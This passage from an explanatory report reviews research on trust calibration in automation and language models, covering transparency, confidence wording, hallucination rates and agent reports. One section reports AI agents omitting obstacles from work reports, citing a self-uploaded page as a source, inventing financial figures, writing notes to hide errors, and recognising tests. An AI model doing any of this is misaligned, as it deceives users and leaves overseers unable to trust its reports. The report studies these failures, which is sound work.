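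Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as grades and English skills, had affected the rating. When the rating was too low, the bars were too low as well. One chart showed an applicant's final grade strongly lowering the rating, although the CV showed an above-average grade. The researchers intended such contradictions to help people notice that the rating was wrong.

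The charts raised people's sense of understanding from 2.58 to 3.04 on a five-point scale but did not help them catch the errors. Participants moved an average of 27 points away from the wrong ratings and 15 points away from the accurate ones. Those who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong ratings than those who did not, but the charts made little difference when the rating was accurate. This analysis was exploratory, but the result is what one would expect if the charts persuaded people without informing them. The charts had no clear effect on trust, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the harm.

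Participants found the inaccurate ratings more surprising than the accurate ones, and the more a rating surprised them, the less they trusted the algorithm. But the charts did not make the inaccurate ratings more surprising. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people may have taken the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality, whatever it contained.

Surprise at a system's output is a good sign of error only if the person's expectation is more accurate than the output. Hunsicker and colleagues cite a study of peer assessment by Kizilcec (2016), in which people who got lower grades than they expected trusted the grading system less. Some of those grades may have been fair. A student who overrates her own essay will be surprised by an accurate grade, and if she then trusted the system less, her judgment of it would get worse.

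More information might show a student why her grade was fair, but only if she can take it in. Afroogh and colleagues cite research in which detailed explanations overloaded people and kept them from developing trust. They also point out that when details reveal a system's limitations and people trust it less, transparency has failed if the goal was to increase trust, but succeeded if it was to show people when not to trust the system.

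### Understanding that comes from years of use

In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) studied 21 British rail signalers, each with at least five years' experience of Automated Route Setting, a system that sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which late trains go first. Signalers watch it and step in when they expect a bad decision. The system doesn't show which route it will set next, so they have to rely on what they know about it.

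The researchers watched each signaler for 90 minutes, recorded what he was doing every five seconds, and gave him a questionnaire about the system. Signalers spent an average of 9% of the time intervening, with a range of 1% to 19%. After excluding sessions with serious disruption, the researchers compared the signalers who intervened most on a given workstation with those who intervened least.

Signalers who intervened less had more trust in the system and were more likely to say they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. They differed from the other signalers more clearly in understanding than in any other aspect of trust, including reliability and competence. Balfe and colleagues conclude that trust in real safety-critical systems may work differently from trust in the laboratory, where reliability usually matters most.

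A simpler explanation is that the signalers all used the same system and agreed that it performed well under normal conditions, whereas researchers in laboratory studies give different people systems of different reliability. An opinion that everyone shares can't explain why some people intervene more than others. Reliability could still be the main reason the signalers all let the system set most of the routes.

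The sample was also small, with 19 signalers and only five in the group that intervened most. With 19 statements and three kinds of activity, the researchers could make 57 comparisons, of which about three would reach significance by chance. They found nine, so the pattern is probably not all noise, but any one of the differences could be due to chance.

The study doesn't show whether signalers who understood the system trusted it more accurately, because nobody checked which interventions were necessary. Signalers who found the system easy to understand also spent more time on things other than signaling. They may have known when it was safe to look away, or they may have become complacent. The cause may also run the other way, with signalers learning how the system worked by leaving it alone.

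### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Shayne Loft and colleagues at the University of Western Australia tested whether transparency helps people tell right advice from wrong. Participants chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. Hazards on the route, such as a thunderstorm, changed these values. An automated aid recommended one vehicle, but it sometimes overlooked a hazard or miscalculated its effect. The map showed the true figures, so participants could check the recommendation.

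In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students completed 100 missions with a less transparent display and 100 with a more transparent one. The less transparent display showed only how much weight the aid gave to time, fuel and visibility. The more transparent one also showed which hazards the aid had counted, what it had added or subtracted for each, and the resulting scores. The aid was right on 75% of missions with both displays.

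| | Less transparent | More transparent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Final choices correct | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Time per correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

The share of correct final choices is a weighted average of the two rates above it. With the less transparent display, for example, it is 0.75 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.825.

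Transparency helped people accept right advice but made no significant difference to how often they rejected wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues also estimated how well people distinguished right advice from wrong and how strongly they leaned toward agreeing with the aid, and both increased with transparency. Better discrimination should have led people to reject more wrong advice, but the stronger tendency to agree roughly canceled this out.

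In 20 practice missions without the aid, students had chosen correctly about 83% of the time. The less transparent aid therefore seems to have added almost nothing to their accuracy, while the more transparent one added three or four percentage points. This comparison is rough because the students were still learning the task during practice.

It is hard to say whether the rise in trust was justified. The aid was no more reliable with the transparent display, so students' estimates of how often it was right should not have gone up. But with that display, the aid did help them make better decisions, which is a good reason to trust it more in Lee and See's sense. Students rated their trust but did not estimate the percentage of the time the aid was right, so we can't tell from their answers whether they thought it was right more often or trusted it more because it helped them decide.

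### Transparency with more and less reliable aids

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), an earlier experiment by the same group, varied reliability as well as transparency. In four groups, 193 people each completed 120 missions with an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable. Both displays showed the aid's final scores, but only the more transparent one showed how the aid had calculated them.

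The rate of correct acceptances was 88% with the less transparent display and 94% with the more transparent one. People did worse with an unreliable aid when the display was less transparent, but reliability made no significant difference when it was more transparent. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency prevented the disuse that unreliable automation usually causes.

This is less certain because their measure counted an acceptance as correct only if the participant also judged correctly whether the aid's information was accurate. Someone who chose the right vehicle but missed a harmless mistake in the calculation counted as having failed. The more transparent display showed the calculation, so it would have helped people notice such mistakes even if they accepted advice no more often. Tatasciore's experiment did not have this requirement and still found an improvement, which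 suggests that at least part of the effect is real.

Again, transparency did not help people reject wrong advice. Those with the 90% aid rejected 67% of its wrong recommendations with the less transparent display and 65% with the more transparent one. With the more transparent display, those with the 65% aid rejected 76%. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people with the 90% aid did not look closely at the extra information. This would be a sensible way to save time when errors are rare, but it means transparency did little to help people catch the more reliable aid's errors.

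That evidence is also limited because the 90% aid gave wrong advice on at most 12 missions, so each person had few chances to reject it. The effect of reliability on rejections also did not differ significantly between the two displays.

Average trust was 3.14 for the 90% aid and 2.30 for the 65% aid, and transparency did not change it. (Tatasciore and colleagues later wrongly cited this experiment as finding that transparency increased trust.) Seeing the aid's calculations could add little to what people knew about its reliability, because they had read that it was either "highly reliable" or "only reasonably reliable" and learned after every mission whether it had been right.

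### Confidence ratings for each recommendation

Half of the students in Tatasciore's experiment also saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation. The aid was "highly" confident on half of the missions and right on 90% of those. It was "somewhat" confident on the other half and right on 60%. The students knew what the two labels meant.

This information should have been useful, but students who had it did no better overall than those who did not. When the aid's confidence was high, they accepted 91% of its right advice and rejected 64% of its wrong advice. When its confidence was only moderate, they accepted 87% of the right advice and rejected 74% of the wrong advice. They did take notice of the information, agreeing more readily when confidence was high, but they were no better at telling right advice from wrong at either level.

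Students also had little accuracy to gain. When the aid was highly confident, their final choices were right about 88% of the time, and accepting every recommendation would have raised this only to 90%. On the other missions, their own checking already brought them to about 82%, far above the aid's 60%.

Confidence ratings can help more when they separate right from wrong advice more sharply. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with McGuirl and Sarter's study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. In that study, high-confidence advice was right 89% of the time and low-confidence advice 25%. Pilots who saw the ratings followed bad advice less often than those who knew only the system's overall reliability. Some said they always rejected low-confidence advice, which was the right response three times out of four. In the vehicle task, rejecting such advice would have been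 right only two times out of five.

### Explanations that people can check

The same kind of explanation can help with one task and do nothing for another. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, two with visual puzzles and one with verbal logic questions.

In the first study, 27 students tried to find the missing panel in puzzles made of grids of shapes. They answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and then an explanation of it. The explanation was either a short text written by a language model or a heat map showing which parts of the image had affected the answer. Students could change their answer at each step.

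| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only when they also saw an explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. It isn't clear whether they ended up overconfident, because nobody knows what percentage a confidence rating of 3.81 corresponds to. Their confidence may have been catching up with the earlier gain in accuracy. But the explanation gave them no good reason to become more confident, because it did not help them choose better answers.

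Students had also read that the AI was about 76% accurate. That figure combined the results of two quite different models, one that had scored 87.9% on a standard test and another that had scored 62.5% on the puzzles in the study, so it was wrong for both.

The second experiment compared types of support among 100 students. The AI was right on six out of ten puzzles in every group that had it. Students solved 24.6% of the puzzles without the AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, and no type of extra information helped significantly more than the AI's answer alone. Students who saw the language model's explanations corrected 16% of its errors, compared with 38% for those who saw the probability that the AI assigned to each possible answer. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

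The third experiment gave 80 students logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was again right 60% of the time:

| What students saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
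| With the AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

In this study, the AI's explanations made students more likely to accept its right answers and to correct its wrong ones. Only the students who saw explanations did better than the AI alone, and they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

One plausible reason for the difference is that the LSAT explanations were easier to check. A student can compare an argument in words with a question in words and notice a step that doesn't follow. With the puzzles, she first has to turn the words back into shapes and positions. But the experiments also used different AI models, whose explanations may have differed in quality, so Cohen and colleagues can't tell how much the type of task mattered.

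People's ratings were a poor guide to what helped them. In the LSAT experiment, trust did not differ significantly between the kinds of support, although accuracy differed by up to 25 points. Of the information shown next to the puzzles, students found the probabilities clearest, but seeing them did not make students significantly more accurate.

### Transparency and overall trust

Transparency could improve people's overall opinion of a system even if it doesn't help them judge single outputs. *On the Dual Nature of Transparency and Reliability* (Kaltenbach and Dolgov, 2017) tested this in a simulated coffee factory. The automation was 65% or 95% reliable, and the display showed either one line of information about the system or several.

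Low reliability reduced people's trust in the system when the display showed several lines, but not when it showed only one. Kaltenbach and Dolgov's explanation is that errors were easy to correct and that people with the one-line display had little sense of the system's history. Transparency therefore seems to have made trust more sensitive to reliability by lowering trust in the unreliable system. The result appeared only on the positively worded items of one of their two trust questionnaires, so it needs replicating.

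Participants in Gegoff's experiment learned after every mission whether the aid had been right, which may explain why their trust followed reliability with both displays. A display that shows a system's history should matter more to people who have no other record of its errors.

Results also differ on whether transparency raises trust. Lehman (2019), in *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding*, gave people a simulated military reconnaissance task that they could hand over to automation. Higher reliability raised trust, but transparency did not, and neither changed how often or how quickly people handed the task over. Many preferred to stay in control even when this meant running out of time. Lehman suggests that the main task may have kept them too busy to use the extra information. In contrast, Gegoff and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated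 swarm of vehicles in which transparency raised both trust and accuracy, whether the automation was 70% or 90% reliable.

A display should raise trust when it reveals good reasoning and lower it when it reveals frequent mistakes, so we have no reason to expect transparency to have one consistent effect.

### Telling people about a system's limitations

Another approach is to tell people in advance what a system is bad at. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tried this with 418 UK adults, who judged an AI system that looks for melanoma in photographs of skin. For each of 15 photographs, participants saw the system's melanoma score, a score for how familiar the system was with that kind of image, and a map of the areas that had influenced the system. They then rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy. The 10% of participants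 with the best estimates could earn a bonus.

Before starting, some participants saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both, and others saw none. Another group saw both kinds and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the skin in it was the same.

The examples had little effect. Learning about the limitation did affect people's ratings of individual predictions, but inconsistently. The researchers assessed calibration by comparing these ratings with six measures of the system's performance, such as its accuracy and the share of melanomas it caught. Compared with people who had seen no examples, those who knew about the limitation differed significantly in calibration on three of the six measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy. The two groups' trust in the system as a whole did not differ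 once the researchers allowed for differences between people, such as how readily they trust AI in general.

Each participant saw one of five sets of photographs, and the system did better on some sets than on others. Ventura and colleagues report that which set people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was, while the introduction added only about 3%. They conclude that experience with the system mattered far more than information about it.

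Much of this difference could come from how they measured calibration. Someone who answers 70% for every photograph without looking is perfectly calibrated if the system is right on 70% of her set and 20 points off if it is right on 50%. Her calibration depends entirely on the set, even though her answers are the same. The trust ratings are a fairer test. The set explained 6.4% of their variation and the introduction 5.4%, so experience may have mattered only slightly more than the introduction.

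Calibration did not improve over the 15 photographs, which isn't surprising because participants did not see the correct diagnoses. Knowing that blur can change a prediction also helps only if people can tell which photographs are blurred enough to change it.

### When transparency helps

Transparency can improve judgment only if the information differs between right and wrong outputs. In the LSAT experiment, the AI often assigned a very high probability to its answer even when it was wrong, so the probabilities were little help in spotting errors. The probabilities for the visual puzzles were more informative. Cohen and colleagues used the answers they had already collected to test a simple rule, which accepts the AI's answer if it is much more probable than the next best one and otherwise keeps the student's answer. The rule would have got 69.5% of answers right, while students who saw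 the same probabilities got 60.5% right, so the students did not make full use of the information.

People also need something to check the information against, such as the true figures on the map in the vehicle task. A reference like this is not enough, since Hunsicker's participants had the CVs and still followed the wrong ratings more closely when they saw the charts. A display that makes mistakes obvious probably helps. In the vehicle task, a hazard the aid had overlooked was missing from its chart, while participants in the hiring study had to work out from the CV whether a bar should have been longer.

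Checking also has to be quick enough to be worth the effort. The more transparent display contained more information, but Gegoff's participants averaged 13.5 seconds per correct decision with it and 18 seconds with the other. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the faster decisions to the display's symbols and graphs, since most earlier studies had used text.

Expertise might make transparency more useful, because experts have more knowledge to check a system against. Most of these experiments used students or members of the public. Tatasciore and colleagues cite studies of experts in more realistic settings, including nuclear power plant control and ship navigation, which generally found that transparency improves performance. They also warn that transparency needs care when decisions are urgent, as in navigation.

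The right kind of transparency depends on what the user needs to know. A highlight on the photograph may help the inspector decide whether to accept one mark, provided she can see when the highlight is in the wrong place. She would learn more about how often the program is right from its record on straight joints and repairs.

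## How language models shape the impression of their own reliability

Most of the systems described so far give their output in a fixed form, such as a mark on a weld, and a designer decides what else the user sees. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, writes the answer, the reasons for it and any expression of doubt in the same text. When it works as an agent, carrying out a multi-step task on a computer, it also writes the report on what it did.

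The wording therefore directly affects how reliable a model seems. If the weld program wrote a verdict instead of giving a mark, it could introduce the same wrong verdict with "I am sure" or "I am not sure", and follow it with one line of explanation or ten, while being right just as often. The inspector could still check the verdict against the photograph. People often ask chatbots about things they can't check, so they may have only the text to judge by.

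### The gap between a model's confidence and its users' confidence

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text. When it answers a multiple-choice question, researchers can look up the probabilities it gives to the letters A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to 1. The rescaled probability of the letter it chooses is a measure of the model's confidence. Users normally don't see this number.

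Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared this measure with the confidence of 301 people. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. For the trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

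In the first experiment, 122 people saw the explanations that the models wrote by default. In the table, an AUC of 0.5 is again no better than guessing:

| Model | Right answers | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but very little of this information reached the people reading the explanations.

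People also tended to overestimate how often the models were right. Steyvers and colleagues sorted the ratings into bands, such as 80% to 100%, and calculated:

expected calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of ratings in the band) × |average confidence − accuracy|

With GPT-3.5, people's confidence typically differed from the model's accuracy by about 29 percentage points. The gap was almost the same whether or not people thought they knew the topic well.

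Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked them from across the range of model confidence, so the set had more hard questions than a random sample would. Someone who knew a model's usual score would have overestimated its score on this set. But the choice of questions can't explain the low AUC, which depends only on how people ranked the answers.

### Longer and more confident explanations

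In the second experiment, the researchers had the models rewrite their explanations for 179 other people. Each expressed low, medium or high confidence, regardless of the model's actual confidence. Some were long, some were short, and some were just a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

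With all three models, more confident wording made people more confident. People also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement. But the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the statistical test moderately favored no difference. The charts in Hunsicker's hiring study similarly made people feel they understood the system without helping them catch its errors.

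Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations can be more confident than its probabilities, though they tested neither. Developers train models partly on people's choices between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Models also write one piece of text at a time, so once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation may be an argument for it.

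### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If people respond to expressions of doubt, a model could express doubt only when its confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of a simple rule for doing this. The explanation would begin "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was below one threshold, "I am sure" when it was above a higher threshold, and "I am somewhat sure" in between. For the estimate, they used only the ratings from the second experiment where a person had happened to see the wording that the rule would have chosen.

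In these cases, people's calibration error was lower and their AUC was higher than with the default explanations, for all three models. This is good evidence that readers can use verbal uncertainty, but it comes from a simulation, since nobody in the study used a system whose wording followed the rule. People who did might respond more strongly once they learned that the wording was informative, or they might stop noticing phrases they saw in every answer.

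Better judgments of the model did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also gave their own answer, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could recognize a doubtful answer but could not improve on it. Outside the experiments, someone in doubt can look the answer up or ask an expert, so an honest "I am not sure" from the model could be more useful.

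The rule also depends on how accurate the model's confidence is. Both models that answered multiple-choice questions were overconfident, and if a model gives a high probability to a wrong answer, wording that matches that probability will make the error more convincing.

An AI system's wording can also affect people's confidence in themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes a randomized experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence that an AI system expressed. The effect lasted after the AI was no longer involved, and feedback reduced it but did not eliminate it. Lee and Moray proposed that people rely on a system when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. If so, raising both might not change how much they rely on it, but it could make them less likely to check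 with anyone else.

The models in Steyvers's study are now several generations old, so the gap may well be a different size today. The effects of length and tone seem more likely to have lasted, because they depend on readers as much as on models.

### Guessing instead of declining to answer

The clearest way for a model to express uncertainty is to decline to answer, and leading models differ greatly in how often they do this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures it with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. What the firm calls the "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not answer correctly:

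hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published in October, reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

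It would be easy to misread 59% as the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and never give partly right answers, but one has a rate of 59% and the other 4%:

| | Rate of 59% | Rate of 4% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 600 | 600 |
| Wrong | 236 | 16 |
| Declined | 164 | 384 |
| Share of answers given that are right | 72% | 97% |

The two models know the same amount, but one answers 836 questions and the other answers 616. A person who can't check the answers may well conclude that the first model knows more, even though she has much less reason to believe any given answer from it than any given answer from the second.

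A low rate doesn't guarantee few errors, because it is calculated only over the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Out of 1,000 questions, a model that answers 900 correctly and has a rate of 59% gives 59 wrong answers, while one that answers 300 correctly and has a rate of 11% gives 77. Someone choosing between models needs to know both the accuracy and the rate, ideally for the kind of question they plan to ask.

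### Human-like cues

Text that begins "I am sure" also sounds like a person speaking. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined whether people who see an AI assistant as human-like also trust it more. In July 2026, 270 American Reddit users read a post about COVID-19 vaccines with an assistant displayed next to it. For some, the assistant only summarized the post, while for others it also labeled the topic and checked facts. About half of each group saw a panel explaining why the assistant had produced its output.

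The three functions made people see the assistant as more versatile. No other effect of the display remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and the explanation barely changed how intelligent the assistant seemed. About a quarter of the people who had the explanation panel said afterward that the assistant had given no explanation, so this was a weak test of how reading an explanation affects people.

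The researchers asked people how human-like the assistant seemed, without varying how human-like it was, and compared the answers with how much people trusted its ability, integrity and benevolence. People who thought the assistant intelligent rated it higher on all three. When the analysis controlled for perceived intelligence, people who found the assistant more human-like also thought it more benevolent (standardized coefficient 0.34). The coefficients for integrity (0.07) and ability (0.02) were not significant.

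Perceived reliability is closest to ability, so seeing a system as human-like seems to be linked more to what Everett and colleagues call moral trust than to a higher estimate of how often the system is right. The evidence is only a correlation between answers to the same questionnaire, and people who already thought the assistant had their interests at heart may have been more willing to describe it as a person. Few participants found it very human-like, and the average rating was 2.61 on a seven-point scale. A chatbot with a name, a voice and a memory of earlier conversations could have stronger effects.

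Mao and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that when systems become less reliable, trust falls less if they are human-like. If so, human-like cues would harm calibration most after a decline in reliability, when people most need to revise their estimates.

### Deciding when to let an AI teammate answer

People usually see a chatbot's answer before deciding whether to use it, but they may have to decide in advance whether to let an agent act. Gor, Sung and colleagues studied both decisions in two quiz tournaments (*AI, Take the Wheel*, 2026). Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from 16 agents, which they knew only by nickname. The agents used older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

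In one part of each game, any player or agent could interrupt a question to answer it, but an early wrong answer lost the team points and barred all its members from answering that question. Agents got 29.4% of these answers wrong and humans 20.0%. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game, so they had to decide how much to trust answers they had not yet seen.

The researchers estimated that muting helped eight of the nine teams, which achieved 79% of the gain that was possible with perfect foresight. But teams chose the best moment only 9% of the time. They were too late in 73% of cases, often after the agent had already lost them points, and too early in 18%, by an average of about ten questions out of 20. (Gor and colleagues also state that the average mute came 3.4 questions too early. That doesn't fit their other figures, since the early mutes could pull the average forward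 by at most 1.8 questions.)

In the other part, the humans first agreed on an answer. They then saw the answers of two agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. The humans' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen agent was right 59.4% of the time. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, slightly more than the 77.6% the teams would have reached if they had always known which agent to believe.

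One researcher used recordings of the discussions to note what teams relied on when they revised their answers. The most common reason was that the agents agreed (54.8%), followed by the players' own knowledge (35.0%). Teams rarely cited explanations (4.4%) or confidence scores (2.2%). Decisions based on confidence scores were right only 52.3% of the time. For example, when asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, an agent with a score of 93% answered carbon, while one with a score of 87% correctly answered nitrogen. Scores from different agents are hard to compare unless someone has put them on a common scale.

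Agreement was a much better guide, but it could also mislead. When one agent gave the same wrong answer as the humans, the humans failed to adopt the other agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Overall, they missed only 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct answer. Taking agreement as evidence is usually sensible, since two people guessing independently will rarely make the same mistake. That reasoning is weaker for agents that use the same underlying model or learned from the same text.

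Gor and colleagues also tested which features of an explanation predicted whether the answer was right and which predicted whether people chose it. A language model's rating of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question predicted correctness 76% of the time. Whether the explanation contained quotations was a better predictor of people's choices (70%). Grounding an explanation in evidence from the question was among the best predictors of both. These are correlations, and agents may give better explanations for easier questions.

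Quoted evidence helps only if it is independent of the answer it supports. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes an agent that had to name large lakes and cite a web page. It found the right lakes but could not produce the citation, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited the upload. The citation would have made the answer look better supported than it was.

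The quiz teams improved with experience. When the two agents disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. The teams started with no information about the agents' records, but they could see the agents succeed and fail.

### Reports that leave out obstacles

Someone who gives an agent a long task often learns how it went only from the agent's own report, whereas a quiz team finds out within minutes whether an agent was right. If the agent leaves a failure out of its report, the user will count the task as a success.

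Suppose the inspector asks an agent to compare 100 batches of weld records with the original photographs. For 20 batches, a file is missing and the agent can check only part of the batch. It completes the other 80, so its measured reliability is 80%. The inspector's impression depends on how many of the 20 incomplete batches it reports:

| Incomplete batches reported | Batches that look complete | Share of those that are complete |
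| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 80 | 100% |
| 15 | 85 | 94% |
| 10 | 90 | 89% |
| 0 | 100 | 80% |

The agent does the same work in every row. As it reports fewer obstacles, the inspector's estimate of its reliability rises from 80% to 100%, while the reports become less informative.

Each omission changes the inspector's estimate in the wrong direction. In the earlier delta-rule example, an error lowered an estimate of 80% to 72%. If the report leaves the error out, the estimate rises to 82%, which gives her less reason to check. Koch describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more trust in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. If ten of 90 apparently complete batches are incomplete, the inspector has a 67% chance of finding at least one omission by checking nine at random, but only a 30% chance by checking three.

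When she does find one, she learns more than she would from an ordinary error, because she now knows that a report that mentions no problems doesn't mean the task is finished. She has to doubt all 90 batches, including the 80 that are fine, so it is reasonable for her to trust the agent much less. The agent may also seem to have suddenly got worse, even though its reliability hasn't changed. If it had mentioned the missing files, she could have supplied them.

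Such omissions occur in current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November. The two models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, which the card calls "blocker deception". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, this happened in two tests, with obstacles such as a missing file, and extra instructions in the company's coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce the omissions.

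It is hard to tell from such tests how often users will meet the problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company designs these tests to provoke known kinds of misbehavior, so the rates may differ from those in ordinary use. Models can also recognize a test and behave differently. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi points out that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor, and expects test results to become more misleading over time.

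Other OpenAI models have had related problems. In September 2026, the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said one reason was how the model described its work to users, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Engadget describes a more serious case from testing, in which a model could not find earnings figures for a California county, so it made them up and presented them as coming from a legitimate source. An invented figure is worse than a missing one because the user may act on it.

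Training may encourage misleading reports. When a task is too long for a model to take in at once, the model writes a summary to continue from. TRT Haber's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı* reports that some summaries by GPT-5.6 Sol contained instructions to hide errors, or to be transparent only if someone asked. This happened in 2.15% of its summaries and 0.27% of GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI believes that misleading answers had earned higher rewards during training. This would make sense if whatever assigned the rewards could not fully check the model's reports. All of the incidents involved models in training or testing, and OpenAI found no harm to users.

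### Estimates of how much AI helps

People can misjudge how well they do with AI, as well as how often the AI is right. Koch describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which a total of 698 people solved logic problems like those in the LSAT, some of them with a language model. In the first experiment, people with the model scored about three points higher than the norm but overestimated their scores by about four points.

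*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research nonprofit METR, found a similar gap between perceived and actual benefit. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and for each task the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterward believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

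That slowdown does not apply to current tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026), METR estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4% less, although a small slowdown remained possible for both groups. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers kept tasks out of the study that they no longer wanted to do without AI.

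## When users say an AI system has got worse

Users who say an AI system has got worse are comparing its output with what they expect. The complaint can be true because the output has declined or because their standards have risen, and users can't feel the difference.

Users disagree about whether reports of decline more often reflect a worse system or higher expectations. In an April 2026 Hacker News discussion that included complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, one user wrote that people had been making such complaints since GPT-4 without ever providing evidence, and attributed them to raised expectations. Another reported giving Claude Code almost the same task twice, about two weeks apart, and getting much worse results the second time. Anthropic later confirmed that Claude Code had a fault at the time. But researchers have also measured rising standards for models that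 never changed.

### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two AI models and votes for the better one. The visitor can also vote for a tie or say that both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the visitor votes, so a model's reputation can't affect the vote.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 of these votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of frozen models. A model counted as frozen if its developer published it as a fixed, dated version or if its weights (the numbers it learned in training) were public and fixed. The study left out names such as gemini-pro, which can point to a newer model without notice.

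In their account of a vote, the voter sees answers of quality q₁ and q₂ and has a standard r. She rejects both answers if the better one falls below her standard:

max(q₁, q₂) < r

Suppose a voter comparing two answers rejects both if neither meets her standard, and otherwise picks the better one. If the answers deserve 6 and 7 out of 10 and her standard is 5, she picks the second. If her standard rises to 8, she rejects both, although she still thinks the second is better. Rising standards should therefore produce more rejections but leave the ranking of the models largely unchanged.

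The votes followed this pattern. Overall, 17.1% of votes were "both are bad", and for the same pair of models that share rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose for all fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. In 2024, when people cast 92% of the votes, the stronger model won about two thirds of the votes that picked a winner, with no trend over time. The ranking was less steady in 2023, when there were few votes.

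Meanwhile, the models on the site were getting much better. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet people rejected both answers in 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last. Their standards seem to have risen about as fast as the models improved.

### Other explanations for the harsher votes

Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on subsets of the votes to test other explanations:

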